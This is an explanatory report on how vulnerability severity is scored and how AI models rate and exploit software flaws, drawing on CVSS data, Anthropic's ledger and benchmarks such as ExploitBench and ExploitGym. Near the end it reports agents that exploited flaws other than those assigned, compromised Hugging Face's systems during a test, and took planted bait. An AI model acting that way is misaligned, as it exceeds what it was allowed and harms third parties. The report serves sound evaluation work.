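One volunteer had finished in only 43 minutes and disagreed with the others more than anyone else, so the researchers accepted an offer to do the task again. The second attempt took 48 minutes. It differed from the first on 27.9% of pairs, and reversed the earlier answer on 13.3%. This person therefore disagreed with their own earlier answers slightly more often than two different experts typically disagreed with each other. That is one unusually quick participant, so it says little about how consistent a careful assessor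 would be. (Another volunteer had ranked everything backwards by mistake, which the researchers noticed and corrected.)

These figures probably understate the disagreement over real flaws, though they measure something slightly different. The volunteers were given the eight answers and judged only how severe each combination was. In practice, the formula calculates severity from the answers, but assessors must choose those answers themselves, often from a short or incomplete report. The photo viewer example shows how much the score depends on their choices.

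FIRST has tried to reduce such differences with more detailed guidance. SecurityWeek quotes a co-chair of the working group as saying that the main goal is "a deterministic and repeatable way to score the severity of vulnerabilities". Version 3.1 added rules for several previously ambiguous situations, including flaws in libraries. FIRST also requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the vector with it, so readers can see exactly where assessors still differ.

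### When databases disagree

These choices can change the published score for the same CVE record. The NVD has compared its own answers with those submitted by CVE Numbering Authorities, and it reports that the two sides agreed on six of the eight metrics for CVE-2020-12023. The submitter judged that the attack was complex and would reveal a little information, while the NVD judged that it was simple and would reveal a lot. Under the version 3.1 formula, the NVD's two different answers raise the score from 2.0 (Low) to 4.5 (Medium).

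Some of the NVD's changes follow FIRST's guidance. A submitter rated the attack vector for CVE-2024-45335 as Adjacent, but the NVD chose Local because the software read the malicious file locally. The NVD makes other changes because information is missing. For CVE-2024-43201, it replaced Adjacent with Network, citing a lack of available information. Submitters who leave out details can therefore end up with a higher score than they proposed.

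The same habit explains why the NVD originally scored curl's retry delay bug 9.8, which matches the fourth reading of the photo viewer. The bug had no plausible attacker, yet it got the same score as a flaw that lets a stranger take over a server.

Assessors may also have different products in mind. Red Hat's *CVE-2009-2986* describes a group of overflows in Adobe's PDF reader. Red Hat, which makes a version of the Linux operating system, scored them 6.8, and the NVD scored them 9.3. Both used CVSS version 2, which would produce these scores if Red Hat expected partial damage and the NVD expected complete damage. Red Hat says its scores can differ from other organisations' because the severity of a flaw in an open-source component depends on the version and how the supplier built it.

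A flaw's score can change between versions of CVSS even when assessors' opinion of the flaw hasn't. Attackers exploited another overflow in the same PDF reader in February 2009. It scores 9.3 under version 2 and 7.8 under version 3.1, according to Vulners' *UB:CVE-2009-0658*. One reason, according to the security company Tripwire, is that assessors treated a malicious file from a website as a network attack under version 2, but version 3 classified it as local. Anyone who compares the number of severe flaws across several years needs to know which version produced each score.

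*Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) found similar disagreements in reports about AI software. It looked closely at four reports from Huntr, a site that pays people for finding flaws in such software. Huntr publishes the score that the reporter and the software's maker agreed on. The NVD had scored the same four flaws, but its score matched Huntr's for only one. For the other three, Huntr's scores were 9.3, 9.4 and 8.1, and the NVD's were 8.8, 9.8 and 3.5.

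The largest gap concerned a program that let people change an account's email address without entering the password. An attacker might then use the new address to reset the password and take over the account. Huntr's score included that takeover, although the reporter had never claimed it. As with the photo viewer, the assessors disagreed about how far to count consequences that nobody had demonstrated.

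Four reports are far too few to estimate how often databases disagree. Feng and colleagues note that no benchmark records how much independent assessors differ on the same report. These differences will become harder to see now that the NVD no longer routinely adds a second score.

### Ten thousand "high or critical" flaws

Anthropic gave no scores or vectors with its claim of more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. FIRST requires people who publish CVSS scores to publish the vector too, but this rule doesn't cover a bare label such as "high". Readers can't be sure that everyone who contributed to the total used 7.0 as the threshold for "high".

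The total also combines work by Anthropic and about 50 partners, who examined very different software. A partner rating a flaw in its own product can consider how the product works, while someone rating an open-source library should assume the reasonable worst case. If a flaw's score varies between systems and the assessor publishes only one score, FIRST requires it to be the highest. Legitimate "high" ratings may therefore reflect the worst plausible use of one program and the normal use of another.

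Small changes in the scoring assumptions could move a large share of such a total across the threshold for High. In the NVD data from January 2021, 8,688 records (12% of the total) describe a simple attack over a network that needs no privileges or user action and causes a total loss of only one of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Each scores 7.5. If the attack needed a user to click on something, or the attacker needed an ordinary account, the score would be 6.5 and none of the 8,688 would count as High.

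Assessors can just as easily err in the other direction. Those who don't assume code execution until somebody demonstrates it will, as Ivanti did, leave out some flaws that attackers could exploit. Ten thousand overflows like the one in the photo viewer would add ten thousand to a count of high and critical flaws under three of the four readings, but nothing under the first. In Anthropic's scans of open-source software, Claude usually chose which reading to use.

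## Severity ratings given by AI models

Many of the severity ratings in headline vulnerability counts are a model's own first estimates. This is true of the 6,202 high or critical flaws in open-source software that Anthropic reported in May 2026. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*, which announced a competing tool, reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings from 30 days of scanning, and these ratings also appear to be the tool's own.

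Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* describes over 500 hours of tests by the security company, in which the same prompt produced different severity rankings on different runs. Anthropic's published instructions for sorting scanner results, called *triage*, tell Claude to rank findings by how exploitable they turn out to be, rather than by the severity the scanner reported.

### Four comparisons with human raters

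Anthropic's ledger shows up to three severity ratings for each finding, from Claude, the outside firm and the maintainer. In 2026, Anthropic and Garrity published four comparisons of Claude's ratings with human ratings.

| Month | Who checked Claude's ratings | Findings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Outside contractors | 198 | 89% exact agreement, 98% within one level |
| May | Outside firms and, in a few cases, Anthropic | 1,752 that Claude had rated high or critical | 62.4% confirmed as high or critical |
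| September | Maintainers | Not stated, probably 117 | Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, maintainers 51.3% |
| November | Outside firms | 1,868 | 88.0% exact agreement, 97.9% within one level |

The April and September results differ partly because the comparisons used different judges and different selections of findings. Experts accepted nearly all of Claude's ratings in one comparison, while maintainers rejected almost half of the serious ones in the other.

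### What the outside firms' agreement shows

Carlini and colleagues sent only the most severe findings to the contractors in April. They wrote that if the results held for the rest, Anthropic would have found over a thousand additional critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity. In the Schneier on Security essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and David Lie call the 89% "impressive, but incomplete" because Anthropic had not said how often the model raised false alarms.

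The results did not hold for the next batch. Claude had rated all 1,752 findings high or critical. Anthropic reported in May that 1,587 of them were real and that 1,094 of those deserved a high or critical rating. Claude had therefore overrated the other 493, so its ratings exactly matched the reviewers' for at most 69% of the real flaws. There were about three times as many overrated flaws as false ones (165).

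By 2 November agreement was back at 88%. Anthropic publishes the full comparison:

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 302 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 1,128 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 404 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 34 |
| Total | 189 | 1,222 | 402 | 55 | 1,868 |

Claude rated 1,430 of these findings high or critical, and the firms rated 1,411 that way. Using the firms' ratings instead of Claude's would hardly change the combined count, but it would reduce the number of critical flaws from 302 to 189.

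But the comparison covers only findings in the ledger, which are those Anthropic has reported or plans to report. The firms had judged 6,009 findings valid, so roughly 4,100 are missing from the ledger. Anthropic gives priority to reporting critical and high findings, so a flaw that the firms have downgraded to low is less likely to enter the ledger and count as a disagreement. This probably explains much of why the firms had moved only 4% of Claude's high and critical ratings below high in November, compared with 31% of the real flaws in the May review.

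Agreement "within one level" is also a weak test. Someone who rated every finding in the November table "high" without reading any of them would have been within one level of the firms 97.1% of the time, compared with 97.9% for Claude. Exact agreement is more informative, because rating every finding "high" would have matched the firms on only 65.4% of them.

Claude's rating may have influenced the reviewers if they saw it before choosing their own. The automated triage system at Elastic, a search software company, checks for this problem, which Elastic calls "severity anchoring". The firms also work for Anthropic, although they evidently felt free to reject hundreds of its model's ratings in May.

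### Why maintainers rate lower

Garrity does not say how many findings his September comparison covered, but the smallest number that could produce both percentages is 117. In that case, Claude would have rated 107 findings high or critical and the maintainers 60. The next possible number is 189. A maintainer's rating usually comes from a published advisory, and the ledger then listed 82 CVE records and 77 GitHub advisories. If each rating came from one of those 159 entries, 117 is the only number that fits. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, even in a sample that small.

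The 91.5% figure is weak evidence of how Claude rates findings in general. As of May, Claude had rated only 27% of its 23,019 candidates high or critical. Garrity's sample contains findings that Anthropic chose to report and maintainers had rated, and Anthropic chooses severe ones first. Selecting findings for their high ratings also tends to select those that Claude overrated.

Selection may also affect the maintainers' 51.3%. A maintainer who thinks a flaw is minor may fix it without publishing an advisory or a rating. If maintainers had rated every flaw they received, the share they rated serious might have been even lower.

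Maintainers have information that Claude may lack. Anthropic explains that many projects have their own severity rules, which Claude doesn't have when it rates a finding, so "what one maintainer rates as critical another may rate as low". Maintainers may also know that other code blocks an attack or that hardly anyone uses the affected feature. Such limited use would lower a rating on curl's scale but not a CVSS base score.

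The raters may not be using the same scale, because Anthropic defines severity only as "the assessor's rating of impact". Garrity complained in June that the ledger contained no CVSS metrics. Without them, readers cannot tell which assumption produced a high rating.

Some maintainers also have reasons to rate flaws low. A serious vulnerability can require secret work on a fix, an early release and urgent updates for users, and a company may worry about its reputation. Ivanti's mistake shows that even the people who know a product best can underrate its flaws. People who report flaws have an incentive to rate them high, because bug bounties usually pay more for severe ones. Stenberg writes that it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem, and that over the last few years, the curl project could quickly rate more than 90% of submissions below high severity. He says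 both AI models and human reporters are bad at judging severity.

The firms are supposed to take each project's own rules into account, yet they kept 96% of Claude's high and critical ratings in the November table. The maintainers kept at most 56% in September. These figures cover different sets of findings, and nobody has published a comparison of all three ratings for the same flaws. Still, if the maintainers are right, the human experts Anthropic hired probably made many of the same errors as Claude. The larger disagreement may be between people who look for flaws and people who maintain the software.

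Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer when the two disagree about severity. In May, it estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity bugs. This headline figure used a maintainer's or firm's rating where one existed, and Claude's rating for bugs Anthropic had sent directly to maintainers. Only Claude had rated 175 of the 530, about a third.

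### A test on 240 bug bounty reports

Feng and colleagues looked for the reasons people disagree with models' severity ratings, using reports from Huntr, the bug bounty site for AI software. They selected 240 reports for which the reporter and the software's maker had agreed on a full set of CVSS metrics, and treated the resulting score as correct. The agreed ratings were 43 critical, 77 high, 94 medium, 25 low and one "none".

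Eight models scored the reports, each using up to four prompts. The first prompt asked only for a score, the second asked for step-by-step reasoning about the metrics, the third included a worked example, and the fourth combined the second and third. DeepSeek-R1 got only two prompts because it reasons step by step anyway, so there were 30 combinations of model and prompt.

The best combination gave the correct severity level for 49.58% of the reports. Always answering "medium" would have been right for 39.17%, and an older statistical method based on word counts reached 42.92%. With 240 reports, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so the best models' lead over the older method could be due to chance. Feng and colleagues also trained the smaller models on about 4,000 other reports. The best result was 56.25%, but that figure is optimistic because they used the 240 test reports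 to choose the training settings.

Most of the errors were overestimates. Every combination scored at least 45.4% of the reports too high, and the highest share was 91.0%. One combination's errors were fairly evenly balanced, since it also scored 47.9% of the reports too low. Even the most accurate combination was off by an average of 1.58 points.

Models were worst at recognising low-severity flaws. When the prompt included a worked example but no request for step-by-step reasoning, no model correctly identified more than one of the 25 low-severity reports. Each model rated at most ten of the 240 reports low, and most of those ratings were wrong.

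### Three ways to misread a report

Feng and colleagues compared the models' explanations with the agreed metrics for four reports and found three recurring mistakes.

Models treated possible consequences as if they had happened. One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files, and mentioned that the attacker could use it to plant login keys. The agreed rating for loss of confidentiality was "none", because the flaw itself revealed no data, but every model that gave a usable answer rated it "high". DeepSeek-R1 reasoned that overwriting files could let an attacker run code, which could then expose data.

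The models also treated extensive damage as a change in scope. In one example from the CVSS specification, a flaw in Microsoft Word lets an attacker compromise all the system files on a computer. The scope is unchanged because Word and those files come under the same authority, but all eight models rated it as changed, which raises the score.

When a report left something out, models tended to assume the worst, often noting that the information was incomplete and then choosing a higher severity. Feng and colleagues call this a mistake because CVSS treats missing information as unknown. This criticism is harder to defend than their other two. Some of the models' high scores may reflect a policy that human assessors also follow. FIRST recommends assuming the reasonable worst case for libraries, and the NVD often does much the same when details are missing.

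Feng and colleagues offer a deeper explanation for the scarcity of low ratings: "a low score is a claim of absence". One plausible attack is enough to justify a high score, but a low score requires confidence that no worse attack exists, and a report rarely provides the evidence for that. For example, a photo that crashes a viewer doesn't rule out another photo that makes the viewer run an attacker's code. Maintainers can rule out such attacks more easily because they know the surrounding code.

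This argument implies that both people and models are likely to rate severity too high when information is missing. Elastic warns that analysts commonly assume an attack requires fewer privileges than it does, wrongly mark the scope as changed, and inflate the impact to its theoretical maximum. Feng and colleagues found models making mistakes much like the last two.

There is less evidence for the three misreadings than for upward errors in general. It comes mainly from four reports, and Feng and colleagues did not count how often each misreading occurred across all 240 reports. The agreed scores were negotiated and may be wrong.

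### Would newer models do better?

All eight models were released in early 2025 or earlier, and the oldest, GPT-3.5, was several generations behind by the time the study appeared in October 2026. Feng and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because accuracy did not rise with capability among the models they tested. DeepSeek-R1 was only 45.42% accurate, less than the older GPT-4o. These results are weak evidence about models released a year or more later. The researchers say they will test the newest models when they have the money.

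Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, was tested on four reports with the CVSS specification and a tool for running calculations. It computed every score correctly, whereas DeepSeek-R1 and a large Llama model had each given 9.8 for a set of metrics that scores 10.0. It also answered the Word question correctly, though it may have remembered the example from the specification.

Opus 5.5 still inferred consequences that a report had not claimed. For the program that let people change an email address without a password, it assumed an account takeover and scored the flaw 6.1. Feng and colleagues then had a model rewrite the report in a fixed format that separated the observed effect from the reporter's claims, and Opus 5.5 lowered its score to 4.2. It had scored the flaw 2.4 with an earlier version of the rewrite, which stated that the reporter had not claimed a takeover.

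The original score of 6.1 was too high if the NVD's 3.5 is right, and too low if Huntr's 8.1 is right. Four reports are too few to show how often a current model overrates flaws, but this one shows that a report's wording can still affect the score a lot.

The test also suggests a partial remedy, which is to let models mark a metric as undetermined. When the prompt allowed this, Opus 5.5 and a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, both did so for the attack vector and required privileges in all three reports about libraries. A person could then supply the missing facts. However, restricting a model to what a report has demonstrated can lead it to rate a flaw too low. In the file-overwriting case, Haiku 5.5 counted only the harmless file that the demonstration had created, and scored the flaw 4.0.

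Other research gives some reason to expect improvement. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on more than 31,000 short CVE descriptions, and GPT-5 did best. According to Feng and colleagues, it got about 79% of individual metrics right. But the score depends on eight metrics, and if errors were independent, GPT-5 would get all eight right only about 15% of the time, though errors probably cluster in the harder descriptions.

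*LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026), a review of 23 studies, found none that directly compared models with human analysts in a controlled test. It also points out that matching a published CVSS score shows that a model has learned how people use CVSS, but doesn't show that it judges severity better than they do.

These results don't give an error rate for Claude's ratings in Glasswing. The models in the main Huntr test read other people's reports, whose writers often had a financial reason to stress the danger, while Claude rates flaws it found itself and can run the software to test them. Claude may still lack facts about how people use the software, a gap that neither a stronger model nor a better report format closed.

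### A scanner that rated nearly everything low

AI models do not always inflate severity. Anthropic's OSS Scanner reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl in November 2026 and rated 44 of them low and one medium, so none would have added to a count of serious flaws. Curl may have had few serious flaws left to find, but the scanner at least did not rate minor flaws as serious.

Even these ratings were too high by curl's standards, since the maintainers accepted only five of the findings as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. The scanner could not rate a vulnerability below "low", so any finding it wrongly classified as a vulnerability also received too high a severity rating.

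More information about a project may help AI models rate severity. OpenAI says that Codex Security first builds a threat model of the software and then learns from users' corrections to its severity ratings. During testing, the company reduced the rate of findings with exaggerated severity by more than 90%. It doesn't say how much of the reduction came from the threat models. It also doesn't give the starting rate, so a 90% cut could mean a fall from 50% of findings to 5%, or from 10% to 1%.

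## Exploitable in principle, in a test, and in real attacks

A severity rating often depends on an assumption about what an attacker could do with a flaw. A working exploit shows what an attacker can do, at least with one flaw under one set of conditions. Exploits are therefore better evidence than ratings, both of how serious a flaw is and of what a model can do. But people use "exploitable" both for flaws that have crashed a program in a laboratory and for flaws that criminals have used to break into a company, and published figures come from several stages in between.

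### Six rungs

Exploitability can be set out as a ladder, with the photo viewer from earlier as the example.

| Rung | What someone has shown | In the photo viewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reached | Outside data can get to the faulty code | Opening a photo runs the flawed helper |
| 2. Triggered | The flaw makes the program misbehave | An overlong title crashes the viewer |
| 3. Some control | The attacker can steer what goes wrong | The title changes nearby data in a way the attacker chose |
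| 4. Code execution in a test | The attacker's own code runs, with some protections off | The photo takes over a specially prepared copy of the viewer |
| 5. Works against default protections | The same attack works on the software as people normally run it | The photo takes over an ordinary installation |
| 6. Used in an attack | Somebody has used the flaw against a real victim | Criminals email the photo to people |

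Rungs 4 and 5 can be far apart. Operating systems and browsers have protections that limit the damage from flaws nobody has found yet. Some randomise where data sits in memory. Others, called sandboxes, restrict what a program can do even after an attacker has taken it over. Researchers often switch these protections off in tests, so an exploit that works there may fail on a normal computer.

The ladder suits memory errors best. A flaw that lets strangers log in without a password can do all its harm without a crash or code execution, and Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found several of these. A crash can also be all the attacker wants. The serious flaw that the model found in OpenBSD only causes crashes, but a stranger on the network can use it to crash the machine repeatedly.

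A flaw may also rank low only because nobody has tried to develop a stronger attack. Mythos Preview found an overflow in FreeBSD and wrote an exploit that gave a stranger on the internet complete control of the server. Anthropic's researchers might have expected a standard protection to block any attack, but the model tried one and discovered that the protection did not cover that code. In Linux, the model found several memory flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them over a network, because the kernel has several layers of defence.

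It did write nearly a dozen exploits that let an ordinary user of a Linux computer take full control of it, each combining two to four vulnerabilities. A flaw that is useless alone can therefore be essential to an attack, and the number of exploits can be smaller than the number of flaws they use.

### 605 crashes or ten takeovers

Anthropic regularly tests its models on about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs fuzzers on open-source software. The projects have roughly 7,000 entry points, which are places where a tester can feed data into the code. The model gets one attempt at each entry point, and Anthropic grades the worst crash it produces on a five-tier scale. Tier 1 is a basic crash. At tier 5, the attacker controls which instructions the program runs next, which is close to rung 4.

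Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5. A headline could truthfully have announced more than 605 crashes, or ten takeovers. The first is about 9% of the entry points and the second about 0.14%. (Anthropic describes the ten targets as "fully patched", which means they had all the available fixes. It doesn't mean that protections such as sandboxes were on.)

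The count of low-tier crashes makes Mythos Preview look less exceptional than the tier 5 count does. Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model, reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases and tier 2 in about 100. Mythos Preview therefore produced two to four times as many low-tier crashes, depending on whether the tier 1 figure includes the tier 2 cases. Mythos Preview reached tier 5 in ten cases, and Opus 4.6 in none.

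Later models show the same thing more clearly. In September 2026, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's tests. Anthropic used a smaller version of the test, with about 830 entry points already known to allow crashes.

| Model | Crashed the target | Reached the top grade |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 |

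The three models had similar crash rates but differed at the top grade. The gap there between 4 and 17 is too large to plausibly be chance, although the gap between 13 and 17 could easily be. Models can become hard to distinguish by crash count while their ability to use the crashes is still growing.

### What the 181 Firefox exploits were

The best-known exploit figure comes from Firefox. In early 2026, Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser over two weeks. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe asking the model to exploit the flaws it had reported. They ran the test several hundred times, at a cost of about $4,000, and got two working exploits. They concluded that the model was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

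A month later, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment and gained partial control in 29 more cases. A reader could easily mistake the first figure for the number of exploitable flaws in Firefox.

Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts. Anthropic describes the test in the model's system card. The researchers sorted the crashes that Opus 4.6 had found into 50 categories and gave Mythos Preview five attempts starting from each. To succeed, it had to read a secret file and copy it elsewhere, which JavaScript on a web page can't normally do. The model could look through all the crashes and choose the most promising, and in almost every successful attempt it used the same two bugs, whichever category it had started from. Anthropic counts four distinct bugs that Mythos Preview turned into working exploits, and one for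 Opus 4.6.

| Measure | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Several hundred | 250 |
| Working exploits | 2 | 181 |
| Distinct bugs exploited | 1 | 4 |

The 181 is a good measure of reliability but a poor measure of how many flaws the model can exploit. A model that succeeds in 72% of its attempts is far more useful to an attacker than one that succeeds in fewer than 1%, even if both attack the same bug. Repeatedly picking the same two bugs also took judgement, since the model had to recognise which of many crashes were worth pursuing.

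Anthropic then repeated the test without the two bugs Mythos Preview had relied on most, leaving less convenient ones. According to *Section 3*, an outside guide to the system card's charts, the share of attempts that ended in full code execution (rung 4) fell from 72.4% to 4.4%. Mythos Preview still got at least partial control (rung 3) in 85.2% of attempts.

None of these exploits reached rung 5. The test ran Firefox's JavaScript engine in a setting that imitated part of the browser, without its sandbox or other defences. Carlini and colleagues write that all the exploits in their post ran with every defence enabled, but their footnote on the Firefox test contradicts this. Ben Asher and colleagues were more careful in March, when they called the first two exploits "crude" and said Firefox's other defences would have stopped them. They added that attackers sometimes escape the sandbox, and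 that such an exploit would be one necessary part of a complete attack.

By September, Mythos 5.1 was succeeding in 245 of the 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Opus 5. That leaves almost no room for improvement on the test. Anthropic doesn't say how many distinct bugs these models used, and a model could score 250 by using the same bug every time.

### ExploitBench: how far up the ladder?

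Two public benchmarks from May 2026 measure exploitation more systematically. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on 41 known bugs in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8, a short description of the bug and the patch that fixes it, so it doesn't have to find the bug itself. This resembles an attacker studying a security update and trying to use the flaw before everyone has installed the fix.

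Lee and Brumley object to tests that count a crash as success, because a crash and a takeover require different skills. They divide exploitation into 16 steps in five tiers. A program checks each step, for example by hiding a random number in memory and seeing whether the exploit can retrieve it. No person or language model judges the result. V8's normal protections stay on, including its internal sandbox, which is meant to keep corrupted memory from affecting anything else.

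Each model had three runs per bug, with at most 300 turns per run. A turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. The table gives the number of bugs on which at least one run reached each tier.

| Tier | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the faulty code | 40 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 5 | 24 | 27 | 37 |
| Limited control, inside V8's sandbox | 0 | 12 | 13 | 35 |
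| Control beyond V8's sandbox | 0 | 0 | 2 | 21 |
| Code execution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

At the bottom, Haiku 4.5, a small model that cost 81 cents per run, did nearly as well as Mythos Preview, which cost $204, but only Mythos Preview reached the top. Lee and Brumley also found that some bugs rarely cause a crash, because they make V8 generate wrong code without breaking any memory rule at that moment. A tester who looked only for crashes would miss them.

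Even the count of 18 depends on the set-up. Mythos Preview succeeded on 16 bugs when the harness nudged models to keep going or to wrap up in time. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, count 21 by combining the versions with and without nudges. GPT-5.5 reached code execution on one bug when it ran in OpenAI's own coding tool. Cheng and colleagues compare success to controlling one browser tab, which falls short of taking over the computer because Chrome has a further sandbox around the tab.

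The score doesn't reflect some of what the model did. For one bug, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, and Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. It used an approach that Lee and an earlier exploit's author had once discussed and dismissed as too complex.

Scores have risen quickly since. Mythos 5.1 achieved full code execution in 222 of 410 runs, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra. But the 41 bugs had been public for some time, and OpenAI was worried that the model had learned about them in training, so it built a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an outside summary of the results, gives Astra 39.0% on this set and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5%, down from Sol's 78.5% on the original. The drop doesn't prove that Astra had memorised answers,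 because the newer flaws may be harder and the two percentages may not measure quite the same thing. Still, 39% is the safer guide to how the model would do with a newly disclosed flaw.

While working on the new set, Astra also found two previously unknown vulnerabilities and used them in an exploit. OpenAI reports that in separate expert-led tests, Astra found new flaws in a hardened browser and built an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. This attack reaches rung 5 against a complete product. It would add only a few flaws to a vulnerability count, but it is stronger evidence of offensive skill than thousands of crashes.

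### ExploitGym: with and without protections

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of software, with 898 known vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. Academic researchers designed the benchmark with feedback from co-authors at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The model starts on rung 2, with an input that triggers the flaw, and has two hours to reach rung 4 and retrieve a secret that only unauthorised code could read. A language model then checks whether the exploit used the intended flaw.

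With the main protections off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120. Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with standard protections on. Mythos Preview succeeded again on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21. The four weakest models, which had each succeeded on between 4 and 15 tasks, now succeeded on none. Mythos Preview can therefore exploit 17% of the flaws with the main protections off, or 5% with standard protections on.

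The benchmark's official count includes only tasks in which the model exploited the intended flaw. Mythos Preview obtained the secret in 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 210, but they used a different vulnerability in 69 and 90 of those, respectively. The two models are therefore almost level on secrets obtained, but Mythos Preview leads by nearly a third on the official count, 157 to 120. Sometimes a model found a more useful flaw near the one it was given, and sometimes it gave up on the assigned flaw and looked for another. This is arguably a more worrying skill than the one the benchmark measures.

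The apparent gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 depends heavily on which rung a test measures. The first row comes from CyberGym, an older benchmark of 1,507 known flaws that the model only has to reproduce.

| Test | What counts as success | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproducing a known flaw | 67% | 83% |
| OSS-Fuzz projects | Crash at tier 1 or 2 | 150 to 275 | 595 |
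| ExploitGym, protections off | Code execution | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitGym, protections on | Code execution | 0 | 45 |

On the first test Mythos Preview looks about a quarter better, and on the third about ten times better, so anyone who judged the models by how many flaws they could find or reproduce would have underestimated the change. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* makes a similar point about GPT-5.5, which seemed close to Mythos Preview on older benchmarks because both were near the maximum score.

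A failure in ExploitGym is harder to interpret than a success. Some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit, and nobody knows how many. Others may need more time. With a six-hour limit, Mythos Preview was still adding successes at the end, while Opus 4.6 had stopped improving after about 30 minutes. Across all models and time limits, at least one model succeeded on 239 tasks. Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6, partly because it often stopped early after concluding that a flaw was not exploitable. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), which uses ExploitBench's V8 flaws, warns that evaluations can miss capability if they end whenever the model stops on its own.

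One V8 bug was more serious than it first looked. It crashed only a version of V8 made for developers. In the normal version the same input produced a harmless error message, so someone triaging it might well have called it an ordinary bug. GPT-5.4 turned it into full code execution with protections off, but could not do so with them on, as they are in the product.

More recent models do better. noze reports 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 22.0% for Opus 5, compared with 17.5% for Mythos Preview's 157 successes. These figures are only roughly comparable because Anthropic now describes a version with 869 tasks, uses both two-hour and six-hour limits, and lets each model judge whether its own exploits used the right flaw.

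OpenAI reports that agents taking the ExploitGym test also carried out a real attack, compromising the systems of Hugging Face, a third party that hosts AI models. OpenAI later built a version of the hardest tasks with bait in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went for the bait in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. A benchmark of this kind needs to check both whether a model obtained the secret and how.

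### Which flaws do attackers use?

A flaw reaches rung 6 when attackers use it in a real attack. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a public catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. To be listed, a flaw needs a CVE identifier, reliable evidence that someone has used it in an attack, and a clear remedy such as an update. VulnCheck keeps a broader list. Both lists depend on somebody noticing an attack, tracing it to a particular flaw and reporting it, so a flaw that isn't listed may still have been exploited.

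These lists record past exploitation. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also runs, gives each CVE record a probability that someone will observe attempts to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. A statistical model calculates the probability from information such as the type of flaw, the product and whether exploit code is public, and FIRST updates it daily. If 1,000 flaws each have a score of 1%, someone should observe attempts to exploit about ten of them within 30 days. EPSS doesn't estimate how much damage an attack would do, and it can't score a flaw that has no CVE record, which rules out most of Anthropic's 37,966 candidates.

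CVSS is a poor substitute for such a forecast. Allodi and Massacci tested it in *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014) by matching flaws that attackers had exploited with similar flaws that had no recorded attacks, then comparing the scores of the two groups. Fixing a flaw just because it had a high CVSS score was no better than choosing flaws at random. A public proof of concept was a much better guide, and an exploit for sale on the black market was the best.

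The study used version 2 of CVSS, and attackers' habits have changed since 2014. Still, the result fits the distinction between flaws that are exploitable in principle, in a test, and in real attacks. The useful predictors were signs that somebody had already gone some of the way from the first stage to the last, whereas a severity score mostly describes how much harm a real attack would do. A count of ten thousand "high or critical" flaws therefore doesn't mean that attackers are likely to use all of them.

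### Two exploited flaws out of 442

In November 2026 VulnCheck compared the 442 CVE records it credits to Anthropic with its list of exploited flaws. Two of the 442 (0.45%), CVE-2026-61500 and CVE-2026-26980, were on the list. Garrity presents this as evidence that "the danger narrative isn't adding up" and asks whether the vulnerabilities are any use to attackers.

Anthropic reported the flaws so that maintainers could fix them before attackers found them. A flaw that everyone has patched never appears on a list of exploited flaws, however dangerous it was. The number of reported flaws on such a list would be zero whether Glasswing worked perfectly or every flaw was trivial.

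That reply is only partly convincing, because attackers also use flaws after the fix is out. Carlini and colleagues themselves say that a large fraction of real harm comes from such flaws, since many systems stay unpatched and attackers can use the patch to find the flaw. The 442 are public, so attackers have had some opportunity to use them, and Garrity can reasonably treat their exploitation record so far as mild evidence against the more alarming predictions.

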